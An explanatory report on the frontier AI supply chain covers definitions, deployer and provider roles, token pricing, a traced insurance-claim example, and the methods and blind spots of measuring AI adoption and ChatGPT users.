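# Who deploys, uses and profits from frontier AI systems

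## What does it mean to deploy, use or profit from a frontier AI system?

Frontier AI systems are products and services that run on the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Google's Gemini 4. A general-purpose model can write, translate, program and analyse documents without separate training for each task, so the same model may run a chatbot, a programming tool and a bank's internal search engine. Only a few companies train such models, but many more run them, sell them, build them into other products or use them at work, and a single answer usually depends on several of these companies. Who deploys frontier AI, and who profits from it, depends a good deal on how "deploy" and "profit" are defined.

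### Where the frontier begins

No definition of frontier AI is generally accepted, as *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) notes in a survey of proposed definitions. Most define it either by what a model can do or by how much computing was used to train it.

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, adopted at the Seoul AI summit in 2024, cover general-purpose models or systems that perform a wide variety of tasks and match or exceed the most advanced ones. Read literally, this includes only the leading model and its equals. Other definitions are looser. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside inspection of AI companies, includes any model no more than a year behind the state of the art on a broad set of capability tests. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, includes any model that outperforms all others that have been widely deployed for at least 12 months. Under both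 of these looser definitions, the frontier spans about a year and moves over time, so a model can drop out of it without being changed.

Legislators have mostly preferred training compute, the number of arithmetic operations a computer performs while it trains the model. Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models* compares it to counting how often the beads move on an abacus. California's SB 53, which Counsel Stack reproduces, sets the threshold at more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning. A machine performing a billion billion operations every second would need about three years to reach that total. New York and Illinois use the same figure. The European Union uses a lower threshold of 10²⁵. Its law presumes that a model above that threshold poses "systemic risk" unless the developer can show that it is less capable than the most advanced models.

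Compute is a practical basis for a threshold because there are reasonably authoritative ways to measure it, a developer can estimate it before the model exists, and whoever runs the data centre may be able to verify it, as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) explains. But it is a weak guide to capability, and it is getting weaker. Maldonado points out in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* that no model on the market had crossed 10²⁶ when the US government first used the number in 2023. Grok 3 crossed it in February 2025, and the research group Epoch AI projects more than 200 such models by 2030. Developers can also train a small model to imitate a large one, which gives it much of the larger model's ability with a fraction of the compute, and newer "reasoning" models do much of their computing when they answer a question rather than in training. *The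 California Report on Frontier AI Policy* concludes that a compute threshold works best, if at all, as an easy first filter.

US federal policy has since taken the opposite approach. The White House's June 2026 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, has the director of the National Security Agency designate "covered frontier models" using a classified test of their cybersecurity ability. This criterion is closer to what worries the government, but outsiders cannot check where the threshold is.

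A definition based on capability works better for determining who uses frontier AI, since users choose a model for what it can do. However, the available figures rarely separate frontier models from others. Developers sell small, cheap models alongside their best ones, and a company's total users or revenue cover the whole range.

### The chain of actors

Chip makers are the furthest from the user. Nvidia and AMD design AI processors, and TSMC manufactures them. Cloud companies, the three largest of which are Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud, buy the chips in bulk. A cloud company that runs a finished model on its computers for customers is the model's host. The developer, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, trains the model, often on rented cloud computers. An integrator builds the model into its own product, such as a program that drafts contracts. A deployer is an organisation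 that uses such a product in its work, like the law firm that buys the program. The end user is the person who types the instruction or reads the result, here a lawyer. An affected person is someone whose interests depend on what the program writes but who may never use it, such as the other party to the contract.

Real relations are more complicated than this row of figures. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) traces links between AI organisations, starting from 36 model developers. It uses more than 13,000 public news articles, press releases and blog posts to build a network of about 9,700 actors. Some links in the network are indirect, and some form loops. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, appears as a customer for OpenAI's models through a Microsoft licence, and data from users flow back up the network to improve the models. The network is densest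 around the large developers, where the search began, and it cannot include deals that nobody announced.

*AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) describes a medical app that summarises doctors' visits. One organisation trains the language model, and another adapts it using patient data from two hospitals. Each participant in such a chain typically knows its direct suppliers and perhaps their suppliers, but not the whole chain.

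### Two senses of "deploy"

AI companies say they "deploy" a model when they release it, while a hospital says it "deploys" an AI system when its doctors start working with it. Both meanings appear in law.

SB 53 uses "deploy" in the developers' sense. A developer deploys a frontier model when it lets an outside party use, alter or copy the model, or build it into other software. Giving an outside party the model mainly for evaluation does not count. Under this definition, a developer whose engineers work every day with an unreleased model has not deployed it.

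The EU's AI Act distinguishes providers, which release AI models or systems, from deployers, which use AI systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 3*, a provider develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has someone develop it, and then places it on the market or puts the system into service under its own name or trademark, whether or not it charges. A deployer is a person or body "using an AI system under its authority", except in the course of a personal, non-professional activity. The 2026 amendments left both definitions unchanged, as the consolidated text in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* shows.

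That exception excludes a very large number of people. A doctor who asks a chatbot for a recipe at home is not a deployer, but the hospital where the doctor uses it to write discharge letters is. A self-employed translator who uses it on a client's text is both deployer and end user, since the definition covers individuals as well as organisations. The wording is less clear about whether an employer is using the system "under its authority" when an employee pastes office documents into a private account without permission.

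An integrator counts as a "downstream provider" because it offers its own system that contains a model. A single chain can therefore have two providers, one for the model and one for the product, with different legal duties. The Act also applies to affected persons in the EU, and its thirteenth recital, which Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 13* reproduces, states that a system may affect people other than its deployer. However, none of the 68 numbered definitions in Article 3 is for "affected person" or "end user".

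### Tokens, subscriptions and open weights

Developers sell access in two main ways. A subscription lets a person or team use a finished product, such as ChatGPT or Claude, usually for a fixed fee. An API (application programming interface) lets another company's software send requests to the model and receive answers, and the developer charges by the amount of text sent and received. Integrators mostly need an API.

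Providers charge by the token, a fragment of text that averages about four characters, or three-quarters of a word, in English. Output tokens cost more than input tokens. On Anthropic's *Pricing* page of October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 costs $4 per million tokens of input and $20 per million of output. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists that more capable model at $8 and $40, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists prices of $10 and $50. Reasoning models also produce intermediate working, which OpenAI counts as output tokens although it does not appear in the answer.

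The two kinds of sale are becoming harder to tell apart, since OpenAI now also publishes token rates for use inside ChatGPT. Token counts also do not translate directly into money, because prices per token vary. Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5 costs an eighth as much per token as Fable 5.2, and Anthropic's batch service halves the price for customers who can wait for their answers.

Some developers let anyone download a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Anyone with suitable computers can then run such an open-weight model without sending requests to the developer or paying it by the token. The developer has no records of this use unless whoever runs the model shares them.

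### One insurance claim, traced

Suppose a pipe bursts in a flat and the tenant claims on a home insurance policy. The insurer's claims staff work with an assistant bought from a software firm. The firm uses Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 rather than training its own model, and it gets access through Amazon Bedrock, an AWS service that sells access to models from many developers.

A claims handler opens the file and asks for an assessment. The software firm's program gathers the tenant's letter, the plumber's invoice and the policy, puts its standing instructions before them, and sends it all to Bedrock. There Amazon's computers run the model and return a summary with a recommendation to pay, refuse or ask for more evidence. The handler reads it and decides, and the tenant gets the decision by letter.

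Suppose the bundle is 25,000 tokens and the answer is 1,000, plus 4,000 of hidden reasoning. At Anthropic's list prices, the input costs 10 cents and the output 10 cents. Amazon sets its own regional prices, so the true figure may differ slightly. The same work would cost 40 cents with Fable 5.2 and 50 cents with GPT-6 Astra. Payment follows the same route as the request. The insurer pays the software firm perhaps $2 a claim, the software firm pays Amazon 20 cents, and Amazon pays Anthropic the share set in their contract.

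| Party | Role | Pays for the assistant | What it can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenant | Affected person | Nobody directly | The insurer's letter |
| Claims handler | End user | Nobody | The file and the recommendation |
| Insurer | Deployer | The software firm | The file, the recommendation, the decision and any later complaint |
| Software firm | Integrator | Amazon | Its own instructions, and requests and answers as far as its contract with the insurer allows |
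| Amazon | Host | Anthropic | Token counts and bills; it processes every request and may keep some |
| Anthropic | Developer | Its own suppliers | Income from Amazon, but no requests or answers |

Anthropic cannot see custom一ers' use of its models in the last row because of how Amazon built the service. According to AWS's *Data protection*, a developer delivers its model to AWS, which copies it into accounts that the developer cannot enter, so the developer has no access to the logs, the customers' prompts or the model's replies. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* states that Amazon stores all traffic for Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 for up to 30 days to look for abuse, with exceptions for some customers, and that for most OpenAI models it stores only the traffic that its automatic filters flag. Amazon does not share this traffic with the developers.

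Such arrangements can change at short notice. In June 2026 the security analysts at Securosis complained in *AWS Destroyed the Value Proposition for Bedrock* (2026) that Amazon had just broken its promise to keep prompts away from developers, a promise that had led many regulated firms to choose Bedrock. AWS's *Data retention* described a setting that let Amazon share customers' data with developers, and certain models required it. An insurer that had read the terms only in spring might therefore have been wrong by summer about who could read its claims. A later version of the documentation marks that setting as "legacy" and offers another, under which Amazon's own staff carry out any human review.

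On Microsoft's cloud, which company handles the data depends on the model the software firm picks. Microsoft hosts OpenAI's models itself and does not make prompts available to OpenAI. Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* explains that Anthropic operates the Claude service, on Microsoft's computers for some models and on its own infrastructure for others. Anthropic can review content that its safety systems flag, and Microsoft names Anthropic as the data processor. Microsoft still sends the bill for Claude, so the invoice is not a reliable guide to who handles the data. Microsoft charges in units of one cent, and the tenant's claim would add 20 units to a single line on the software firm's invoice.

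### Companies with several roles

The insurance example is simpler than most real cases because each role belongs to a different party. Google, for example, develops the Gemini models, hosts them on Google Cloud and builds AI summaries into its own search engine. It also sells Anthropic's Claude through Google Cloud, in one version that Google manages and another that Anthropic manages, so a customer who prefers Claude to Gemini may still be buying from Google.

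Microsoft hosts OpenAI's models, puts them into its own products and resells Claude. Cen and colleagues also list its AI division among their 36 model developers. Microsoft is also a deployer when its employees use any of this at work. "Microsoft deploys frontier AI" could refer to any of these activities, and readers can learn little about the rest from figures for one of them. The number of actors also depends partly on how researchers group related companies. Cen and colleagues had to decide whether Google DeepMind, Google Cloud and Alphabet are one organisation or three, and for their analysis they merged DeepMind and Alphabet into Google.

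### Revenue, profit and unpaid value

Revenue is what customers pay. In the example, the software firm takes in $2, Amazon 20 cents and Anthropic some part of the 20 cents. Together these come to more than the $2 the insurer spent, because several companies record the same money as revenue. Totals for "AI revenue" that mix integrators, hosts and developers double-count in the same way.

Profit is what remains after costs. The software firm has to pay Amazon, its programmers and its sales staff. Amazon has to pay for chips, buildings and electricity. Anthropic has to recover what it spent on training and fund its next model. A company's revenue can grow quickly while it loses money on every customer, so revenue alone doesn't show who profits.

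AI systems also create value that nobody pays for. If the assistant costs $2 and saves the handler time worth $10 to the insurer, the insurer gains $8 that doesn't appear in any AI company's accounts. Economists use the term "consumer surplus" for the equivalent gain to a consumer, which is the difference between what someone would have been willing to pay and the actual price. For a person who uses a free chatbot, the whole benefit is surplus. Sales figures also leave out effects on the tenant, who may gain if the money for the burst pipe arrives in two days instead of two weeks, or lose if the assistant misreads the policy and the handler follows it.

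### Why the roles need separating

Suppose Anthropic releases a new version of the model, the software firm switches to it, and the assistant begins to misread the policy, treating burst pipes as gradual leaks, which aren't covered. Anthropic shaped the model's behaviour but cannot see the claims when the model runs on Bedrock. The software firm can rewrite its instructions, which may fix the problem, but Hopkins and colleagues describe cases of "dispersed control", in which no adjustment downstream can undo a change made upstream and the only remedy is to switch suppliers. Amazon ran every request but had no particular reason to read them. The insurer has the evidence, a rising number of refusals, but it also saves money on each one, at least until customers complain.

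So Anthropic has most of the control over the model, the insurer knows the outcomes, and all four companies earn income. The tenant bears the loss, and has a letter from the insurer but may not know that a model read the claim.

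## How can use be measured, and what does each method miss?

Every company in a chain like the insurer's records only its own part of the traffic, so nobody has a full count of the people who use frontier AI. The claims handler might tell a pollster about using AI at work. A government survey of businesses would count the insurer once, whether one handler or a thousand used the assistant. Anthropic's published usage data would omit this work because the requests run on Amazon's service. Microsoft's estimate of AI users starts from visits to a fixed list of AI sites and apps, so it would also miss this work, and none of these methods would count the tenant.

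### Surveys of people and firms

Surveys measure adoption, or whether someone uses AI at all, and are the only method that questions non-users directly. Pollsters or researchers survey a sample of people and weight the answers to make the sample resemble the population. The results depend on what respondents notice and are willing to admit. Someone whose email program drafts replies may not think of it as AI, and an employee who uses a chatbot against office rules has a reason to hide it. Samples can also be too small for detailed breakdowns. *Who Uses AI?* (Yin and Ogut, 2026) points out that a single round of a national survey often has too few respondents to give a rate for each occupation.

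The measured adoption rate depends heavily on how often someone must use AI to count as a user. In February 2026 the polling company Gallup asked 23,717 US employees how often they used AI in their jobs. Half used it at least sometimes, 28% used it a few times a week or more, and 13% used it daily, according to TechRadar's *Is this the tipping point for AI at work?* *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note that compares three surveys, gives a similar spread from the Real-Time Population Survey of November 2025. About 41% of the workforce used generative AI for work, 35% had used it in the previous week, and 12% had used it every day.

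Surveys of firms also rely on one person to answer for everybody in the business. The US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey samples 1.2 million businesses and receives about 20,000 responses in each two-week round. In late 2025, around a tenth of respondents said they did not know whether their business used AI. The sample also mirrors the population of US firms, 57% of which have fewer than five employees, so the headline rate mostly describes very small businesses.

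From September 2023 to October 2025, the Bureau asked whether the business had used AI in the previous two weeks "in producing goods or services". In November 2025 it replaced those words with "in any of its business functions". The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) shows that measured adoption immediately rose from about 10% to 17%. European data help explain the jump. Among EU firms that use AI, about 21% use it in production, while 35% use it for marketing and sales, which the old American wording tended to miss.

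The revised question may still miss many firms that use AI. Before the change, about 7% of US firms reported using AI in production. If the relation between production use and any use were the same as in Europe, about 34% of US firms would be using AI for some purpose, twice the share the revised question found. The St. Louis Fed economists suspect that the European questionnaire prompts more firms to answer yes because it lists eight specific technologies instead of asking one general question.

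The revision also meant that new results could not be compared directly with earlier ones. Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* supports the new wording, but reports that a Census economist who works on the survey opposed the change because the Bureau could no longer track growth from 2023 onwards.

### How developers classify conversations that their staff do not read

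A developer's own records contain millions of actual requests, which surveys lack. Having staff read them would be slow and would expose private and business matters. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes how Anthropic has its own model read them instead.

1. A model reads each conversation and describes, for instance, what the user wanted, with instructions to leave out private details. Ordinary software adds facts that need no judgement, such as the number of turns.
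2. The system turns each description into a list of numbers, chosen so that similar meanings give similar numbers, and groups neighbouring descriptions into clusters.
3. It discards any cluster with too few separate accounts or conversations, since a very small group could identify a person or a company.
4. A model reads samples from each remaining cluster and writes a title and a summary, again without private details.
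5. A further check by a model removes clusters whose summaries still contain private information.
6. The system arranges the clusters from broad ("writing assistance") to narrow (help with writing a dark comedy), and analysts browse the result.

Running Clio on 100,000 conversations cost about $49. To test accuracy, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial chats on known topics, and Clio put 94% of them in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. Artificial chats written to fit a category are probably easier to sort than real ones, so Clio's accuracy on real chats is probably lower. An audit of 5,000 real conversations found no private information in the final clusters, but the team could not guarantee privacy mathematically because the standard techniques are hard to apply to free-text summaries.

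OpenAI sorts messages into categories fixed in advance. For *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues sampled about 1.1 million conversations and took one message from each. A program first removes names and other identifying details. A small model, GPT-5 mini, then reads the message with up to ten earlier ones and answers a preset question, such as whether the message is likely to be part of paid work, by choosing from a fixed list of answers. The researchers receive only these labels.

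OpenAI has classified 100,000 messages a month for Signals, its regular public release of usage data, and added random noise to the totals. The noise limits what anyone could learn about a single message from the statistics. It also makes figures for small groups, such as messages on one topic in one US state, less reliable than global figures.

Clio can find uses that nobody at Anthropic had anticipated. OpenAI's fixed labels make it easier to compare usage from month to month, but an unforeseen use ends up under "other" or in the nearest category.

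### Errors in the labels and gaps in the sample

To check their classifiers, Chatterji and colleagues had people label 149 messages from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. Kappa between the model and the most common human label was 0.83 for whether a message was work-related, 0.56 for its topic, and 0.14 for whether the user seemed satisfied. Between pairs of people it was only 0.66, 0.47 and 0.20, so much of the disagreement comes from vague categories. The split between work and private use is therefore fairly reliable, the topic shares are less so, and the satisfaction scores are close to noise.

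Changing the classifier can also create an apparent trend. In *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025) measured how often users handed Claude a whole task rather than working through it with the model. On the same conversations, the share was 49% with Claude Sonnet 4 as the classifier and 45% with the older Sonnet 3.7. They ran the comparison because the previous report had used Sonnet 3.7, and the four-point difference would otherwise have looked like a change in users' behaviour.

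Each company chooses its own categories. *Where can AI be used?* (2026) compares three of these systems. Anthropic sorts conversations into groups of tasks from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of what each occupation does. Microsoft uses a broader O*NET level called work activities. OpenAI also labels messages by work activity, but reports them in still broader groups, alongside 24 categories of its own. Percentages from different companies therefore rarely measure the same thing. For example, programming accounts for 4.2% of all ChatGPT messages and 33% of the Claude conversations that have some link to an occupation. The two products also attract different users.

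Exclusions can distort the results more than labelling errors do. The first study using Clio left out business and API customers. Chatterji and colleagues left out ChatGPT's business, enterprise and education plans, deleted conversations, and users who had opted out of model training, gave their age as under 18 or had not logged in. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), updated in October, still excludes enterprise accounts and the programming tool Codex, and warns that it probably underrepresents business and technical use.

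Such gaps can make growth look like decline. Between July 2024 and July 2025, technical help fell from 12% to about 5% of ChatGPT messages. Chatterji and colleagues suggest that programmers had moved to tools that use the models through the API, which their data did not cover.

Anthropic now continuously samples conversations from more channels and distinguishes between chat, its office agent Cowork, its programming agent Claude Code, and API requests that customers send to it directly. It does not cover requests made through another company's cloud. The wider coverage also shows that a "conversation" is an inconsistent unit of use. The median blog post took 13 rounds of exchange in chat or Cowork, but a single human prompt in Claude Code. Counting messages instead would give the median post from chat or Cowork 13 times the weight of the one from Claude Code.

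Even complete records of one product would describe only that product's users. Yin and Ogut divide each occupation's share of Claude conversations by its share of US employment. Computer and mathematical occupations account for 32% of consumer conversations and 3.4% of employment, a ratio of about 9. Food preparation accounts for 0.7% of conversations and 8.8% of employment, a ratio of 0.08.

They then rebuilt a measure that economists use to study AI's effect on jobs, changing only the source of the conversation data. The estimated effect on employment varied by a factor of 1.9, and switching from Anthropic's consumer data to its enterprise data reversed the sign. Collecting more conversations from the same platform would not remove this bias, because it comes from who uses the platform.

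The ratios also need careful interpretation, because a classifier identifies the task, not the person's job. In a survey of its users, Anthropic found that managers made up 23% of respondents, while management tasks made up only 4% of sessions. A low ratio may mean that people in an occupation avoid Claude, or that they use it for other tasks.

Accounts are also not the same as people. OpenAI counts logged-in users by email address and others by browser cookie, so someone who has two addresses or clears their cookies is counted twice. Outsiders cannot correct for any of this. Anthropic and OpenAI let anyone download their summary tables, but not the conversations behind them, and Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that developers have competitive reasons to publish little.

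### Anthropic's index of use per person

A large country will have a large share of Claude's use simply because many people live there. The Anthropic AI Usage Index, which Appel and colleagues introduced, adjusts for this with one division:

*Index = country's share of Claude use ÷ country's share of the working-age population (ages 15 to 64)*

An index value of 1 means that a country's share of Claude use equals its share of the working-age population. India accounted for 7.2% of use in August 2025 and had an index of 0.27, which implies a population share of 7.2 ÷ 0.27, or about 27%. India's actual share of the world's working-age people is a little under a fifth. The implied share is higher presumably because Anthropic's total leaves out countries where it does not offer Claude, such as China. If the total covered the whole world and India's share were, say, 19%, its index would be 7.2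 ÷ 19, or 0.38. Including every country would therefore raise India's index by about 40%, but it would raise the other countries' values in the same proportion, so the ranking would not change.

The index measures conversations, so a few heavy users can raise it as much as many occasional ones. It is also relative, so if every country doubled its use, no country's value would change. And since the data came from Free and Pro accounts on Claude.ai, a country whose residents prefer ChatGPT, or whose firms buy Claude through a cloud provider, will appear to use little AI.

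### Microsoft's estimate from Windows computers

Microsoft tries to estimate how many people use any AI product. Misra, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Diffusion*, summarise the calculation as a product of three terms:

*AI user share = share of Microsoft users who use AI × share of population with a desktop device × mobile scaling factor*

The actual procedure has more steps, and an invented country shows how they fit together.

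Microsoft starts with telemetry, the diagnostic data that Windows computers send it unless the user opts out. The data show visits to 19 AI sites and apps, including ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek. Microsoft drops anyone with less than 90 minutes of recorded use of any kind in a month, because including people who mostly work on another device would make AI use look rarer than it is. Suppose that 30% of the remaining users visited one of the 19 sites or apps.

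In countries where unusually few people share their data, Microsoft mixes the local figure for the share of people who use AI with the global average. For example, if 20% of users in a country share data, against an average of 40%, the local figure gets a weight of 20 ÷ 40, or one half, and the global figure gets the other half. If the local figure is 30% and the global figure is 20%, the result is 25%.

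Microsoft then corrects for people without a computer. It estimates the total number of desktop computers and tablets by dividing the number of active Windows devices by Windows' market share, then divides that total by the working-age population. It rescales the result so that the country with the fewest devices per person gets 0.1 and a country at the 90th percentile gets 1. If this country has 0.55 devices per person, the lowest has 0.05 and the 90th percentile is 0.95, the factor is 0.9 × (0.50 ÷ 0.90) + 0.1 = 0.6. Desktop AI users are then 25% × 0.6, or 15% of working-age people.

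Microsoft's data do not cover phones, so it estimates phone use from the ratio of mobile to desktop web traffic published by the statistics firm StatCounter. If 15% of people use AI on a desktop and mobile and desktop traffic are equal, Microsoft assumes that 15% use AI on a phone. It estimates that 2.25% (15% × 15%) do both and subtracts them to avoid counting them twice, which gives a total of 27.75% (15 + 15 − 2.25).

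That last step treats phone use and computer use as unrelated. Misra and colleagues acknowledge that people who do one are more likely to do the other, and they expect a slight overestimate as a result. But the error could be large in the invented country, where the true figure would be 15% if every phone user were also a desktop user.

Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) also lists internet access among its adjustments. The published formula has no separate term for internet access and accounts for it mostly through device ownership. Misra and colleagues give a second version that divides the result by the share of people online, which raises Zambia's figure from 12% to 34%.

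The method is valuable because it covers rival products in 147 economies in the same way. However, it records whether people use AI but not how much, and it misses models built into other software. Its data are limited in Russia, Iran and parts of China, and only Microsoft can check the method's first step.

Employers can gather similar records on their own systems. *Adoption Telemetry* (2026) proposes tracking adoption through the sessions, turns and completed tasks that workplace software already logs. It assumes that a human starts each interaction, which is less and less true of agents. It rejects scores for individual employees because they would give staff a reason to distort their use.

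### Routers, payments and company accounts

Some services, most notably OpenRouter, let programmers reach many developers' models through one API. Their logs count tokens on the same basis for competing models, including open-weight ones. But the logs cover only requests that pass through the service, so they miss requests that companies send directly to OpenAI or through Amazon, as well as people's chats in apps. One program running all night can also use more tokens than thousands of people.

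Payment data show which businesses spend money on AI. Ramp, a US company that issues corporate cards and pays bills for its customers, publishes an index based on such data. The figures are available quickly and depend less on memory than people's reports of their habits. They leave out free products and accounts that staff pay for themselves. AI spending is also hard to identify when it is part of a larger bill. The insurer in the earlier example pays a software firm, whose own payment to Amazon may cover storage and ordinary computing as well as Claude. Ramp's customers are also not a random sample of American firms, because they chose to use Ramp.

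Company filings are the most carefully checked source, since auditors examine a listed company's annual accounts and false statements can bring penalties. But they cover money rather than users, and companies have some freedom in how they divide their business into segments. Amazon reports AWS as one segment, so readers cannot separate model sales from the rest. Most private companies do not have to file such accounts, and the revenue and user figures they give journalists are unaudited.

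### Why the US figures differ

Three sources give seemingly conflicting figures for AI use in the United States. Goldman Sachs, using the Census survey, put adoption among businesses at 25% in December 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Goldman Sachs Tracks 208,000 Announced AI Layoffs Against 319,000 Data Centre Construction* (2026). Gallup found that 53% of employees used AI at least a few times a year and 16% used it daily in the third quarter, according to Kemp's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026). Microsoft estimates that 31.3% of working-age Americans used AI in the first quarter.

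| Figure | Unit | What counts as use | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | Businesses, each counted once | AI in any business function in the previous two weeks | Reported December 2026 |
| 53% | Employees | AI at work at least a few times a year | August 2026 |
| 16% | Employees | AI at work daily | August 2026 |
| 31.3% | People aged 15 to 64 | A generative AI product, for any purpose, during the quarter | January to March 2026 |

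Sampling error explains almost none of the gap. Gallup's third-quarter survey reached 21,648 adults and had a margin of error of one percentage point, according to UA.News' *Employee engagement in the US falls to lowest level since 2011*. Differences in timing also explain little of it. In early 2026, Microsoft's figure was 31.3%, Gallup's was 50%, and the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) gives a range of 17% to 20%.

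Whether a survey counts firms or workers explains more of the difference between estimates. Firms with at least 250 employees are 0.9% of US firms but employ 56% of workers, according to Allen. If only those firms used AI, adoption would be under 1% of firms, but most workers would have an employer that used it. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) weights the same Census answers from the winter of 2025–26 by firm and by employment. It reports that 18% of firms used AI and that those firms had 32% of the employees.

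Weighting explains only part of the gap between surveys. The Atlanta Fed's Survey of Business Uncertainty, which questions executives, found in November 2025 that 78% of the labour force worked at firms that used AI. Allen attributes much of the gap between 18% and 78% to firm size, but weighting the Census Bureau's own data by employment closes only 14 of those 60 points. Allen also suggests that Census respondents may think only of substantial uses, after years of being asked a narrower question, and that executives may feel pressure to report AI use as a sign of efficiency.

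Some employees also use AI at firms that do not report using it. In the Real-Time Population Survey, 41% of the workforce used generative AI for work, while by the Census count 32% worked at firms that use AI. The two surveys do not cover exactly the same workers, but even if everyone at those firms used AI, they would not account for the full 41%.

Wording affects which technologies count as AI, as well as which uses count. The Census question has given machine learning and voice recognition as examples, so a business with an automated telephone menu could reasonably answer yes. Microsoft counts only generative AI products. In the executives' survey, the figure was 78% for any AI but 54% for large language models, the kind of model behind chatbots.

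Gallup's 53% is the highest figure partly because its threshold, a few times a year, is the lowest of the four. That figure is a fair measure of how many employees have some contact with AI, while 16% is closer to the share for whom it is part of the job. In February, 28% of employees used AI at least a few times a week. This is close to Microsoft's 31.3% only by coincidence, since Microsoft's population includes students, people without jobs and people who use AI only at home.

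Microsoft's estimate for the United States conflicts with the population surveys and is probably too low. About seven in ten working-age Americans have a job, so Gallup's February figure of 50% of employees would equal about 35% of working-age people, not counting those who use AI only outside work. According to Allen, about half the population reported using generative AI outside work in November 2025, whereas Microsoft's estimate for the second half of that year was 28.3%. Survey respondents may overstate their use or count a single try months earlier. But Microsoft's list of 19 products leaves out AI features inside search engines and office programs, and the company infers phone use from general web traffic.

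### Methods and their blind spots

| Method | What it counts | What it misses | Who controls the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveys of people | People who say they use AI, and how often | Use that respondents do not recognise or admit; detail on tasks | Pollsters, universities, statistical agencies |
| Surveys of firms | Businesses that report using AI | Use unknown to the person who answers; differences in size, unless weighted | Statistical agencies, central banks |
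| Developers' usage records | Messages or conversations, by task | Non-users, rival products, use through other companies' clouds, and often enterprise or coding traffic | The developer |
| Device telemetry | Devices that reach listed AI products | AI inside other software; phones, which Microsoft estimates; how much people use AI | The maker of the operating system |
| Workplace logs | Sessions and tasks on an employer's systems | Private accounts; work that agents start | The employer |
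| Router logs | Tokens per model | Requests that go directly to a developer or cloud; the people behind the tokens | The routing service |
| Payment data | Businesses that pay AI suppliers | Free use, employees' own subscriptions, AI on larger bills | The payments company |
| Company filings | Revenue and costs by segment | Users; AI income within a larger segment; most private companies | The company, under accounting and securities rules |

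## Which people use frontier AI, and in which countries?

More people use ChatGPT than any other chatbot whose numbers are public. The baseline for its usage is the September 2025 study by Chatterji and colleagues, which analysed 1.5 million conversations, according to OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*. In July 2025, about 700 million people used ChatGPT's consumer plans each week and sent 18 billion messages, or roughly 26 each.

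Most of those messages were unrelated to work, and the share of such messages on these consumer plans rose from 53% in June 2024 to 73% in June 2025. Work messages more than tripled over that period, from 213 million to 716 million a day, but other messages grew eightfold, from 238 million to 1.9 billion. The shift came mainly from existing users changing how they used ChatGPT, rather than from new users with different habits.

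Nearly 80% of conversations fell under practical guidance, information-seeking or writing. About a tenth of all messages asked for tutoring or teaching. Only 1.9% concerned relationships and personal reflection, although that share of the June 2025 total is about 50 million messages a day. An earlier ranking, compiled by hand from online posts and articles, had put therapy and companionship first, but Chatterji and colleagues think those posts were unrepresentative.

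### From 700 million to 1.2 billion

ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users in late February 2026, according to CTV News' *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users*. The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years* reports that the number passed one billion in August and that OpenAI was citing 1.2 billion by late September. RTTNews' *OpenAI Expands Dots AI To ChatGPT Plus With New Automation* (2026) gives the same figure in December.

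It is hard to tell from these figures whether growth is speeding up. In a November interview with Kantrowitz in *OpenAI*, Adam Fry, who leads ChatGPT's consumer product, said ChatGPT had gained 200 million users in two months. But if the total was already 1.2 billion in September, it had hardly grown since. The September figure may have included other products, since OpenAI called it its "collective" total, so ChatGPT alone could have reached 1.2 billion later.

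Other companies mostly report monthly users, a count that includes people who don't use the product every week. Google announced 900 million for Gemini in May 2026, and Meta claimed a billion for Meta AI a year earlier. According to The News in Data, the research firm Sensor Tower applied the same method to several apps in May and estimated 1.1 billion monthly users for ChatGPT, 662 million for Gemini and 245 million for Claude. Adding these figures together would double-count people who use two assistants.

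### Age and gender

Young adults were heavily overrepresented in 2025. Chatterji and colleagues found that people under 26 sent nearly half of all ChatGPT messages from adults. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) reports that under-35s still sent the most messages in the first quarter of 2026, but that over-35s had a growing share. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that by the second quarter this share was higher than a year earlier in almost every country, and more than ten percentage points higher in France and Czechia.

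These figures are shares of messages, so people who send more messages count for more. They cover only users who gave their age. They also leave out Codex, so if young programmers moved their work there, the over-35s' share would rise even if people over 35 used ChatGPT no more than before.

The gender gap among ChatGPT users seems to have closed. In the months after ChatGPT's launch, about 80% of active users whose names OpenAI could classify had typically masculine names. The share with typically feminine names was 37% in January 2024 and 52% in July 2025, and it was still above half in 2026.

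OpenAI does not ask users for their gender. It compares their first names with lists of the gender people usually associate with each name, and drops names that are not clearly one or the other. WIPO's *Creating a World Gender Name Dictionary* explains that such lists work best when combined with a person's nationality, because naming customs differ between countries. Andrea, for example, is usually a man's name in Italy and a woman's name in Germany. An account may also carry a nickname or belong to a whole family.

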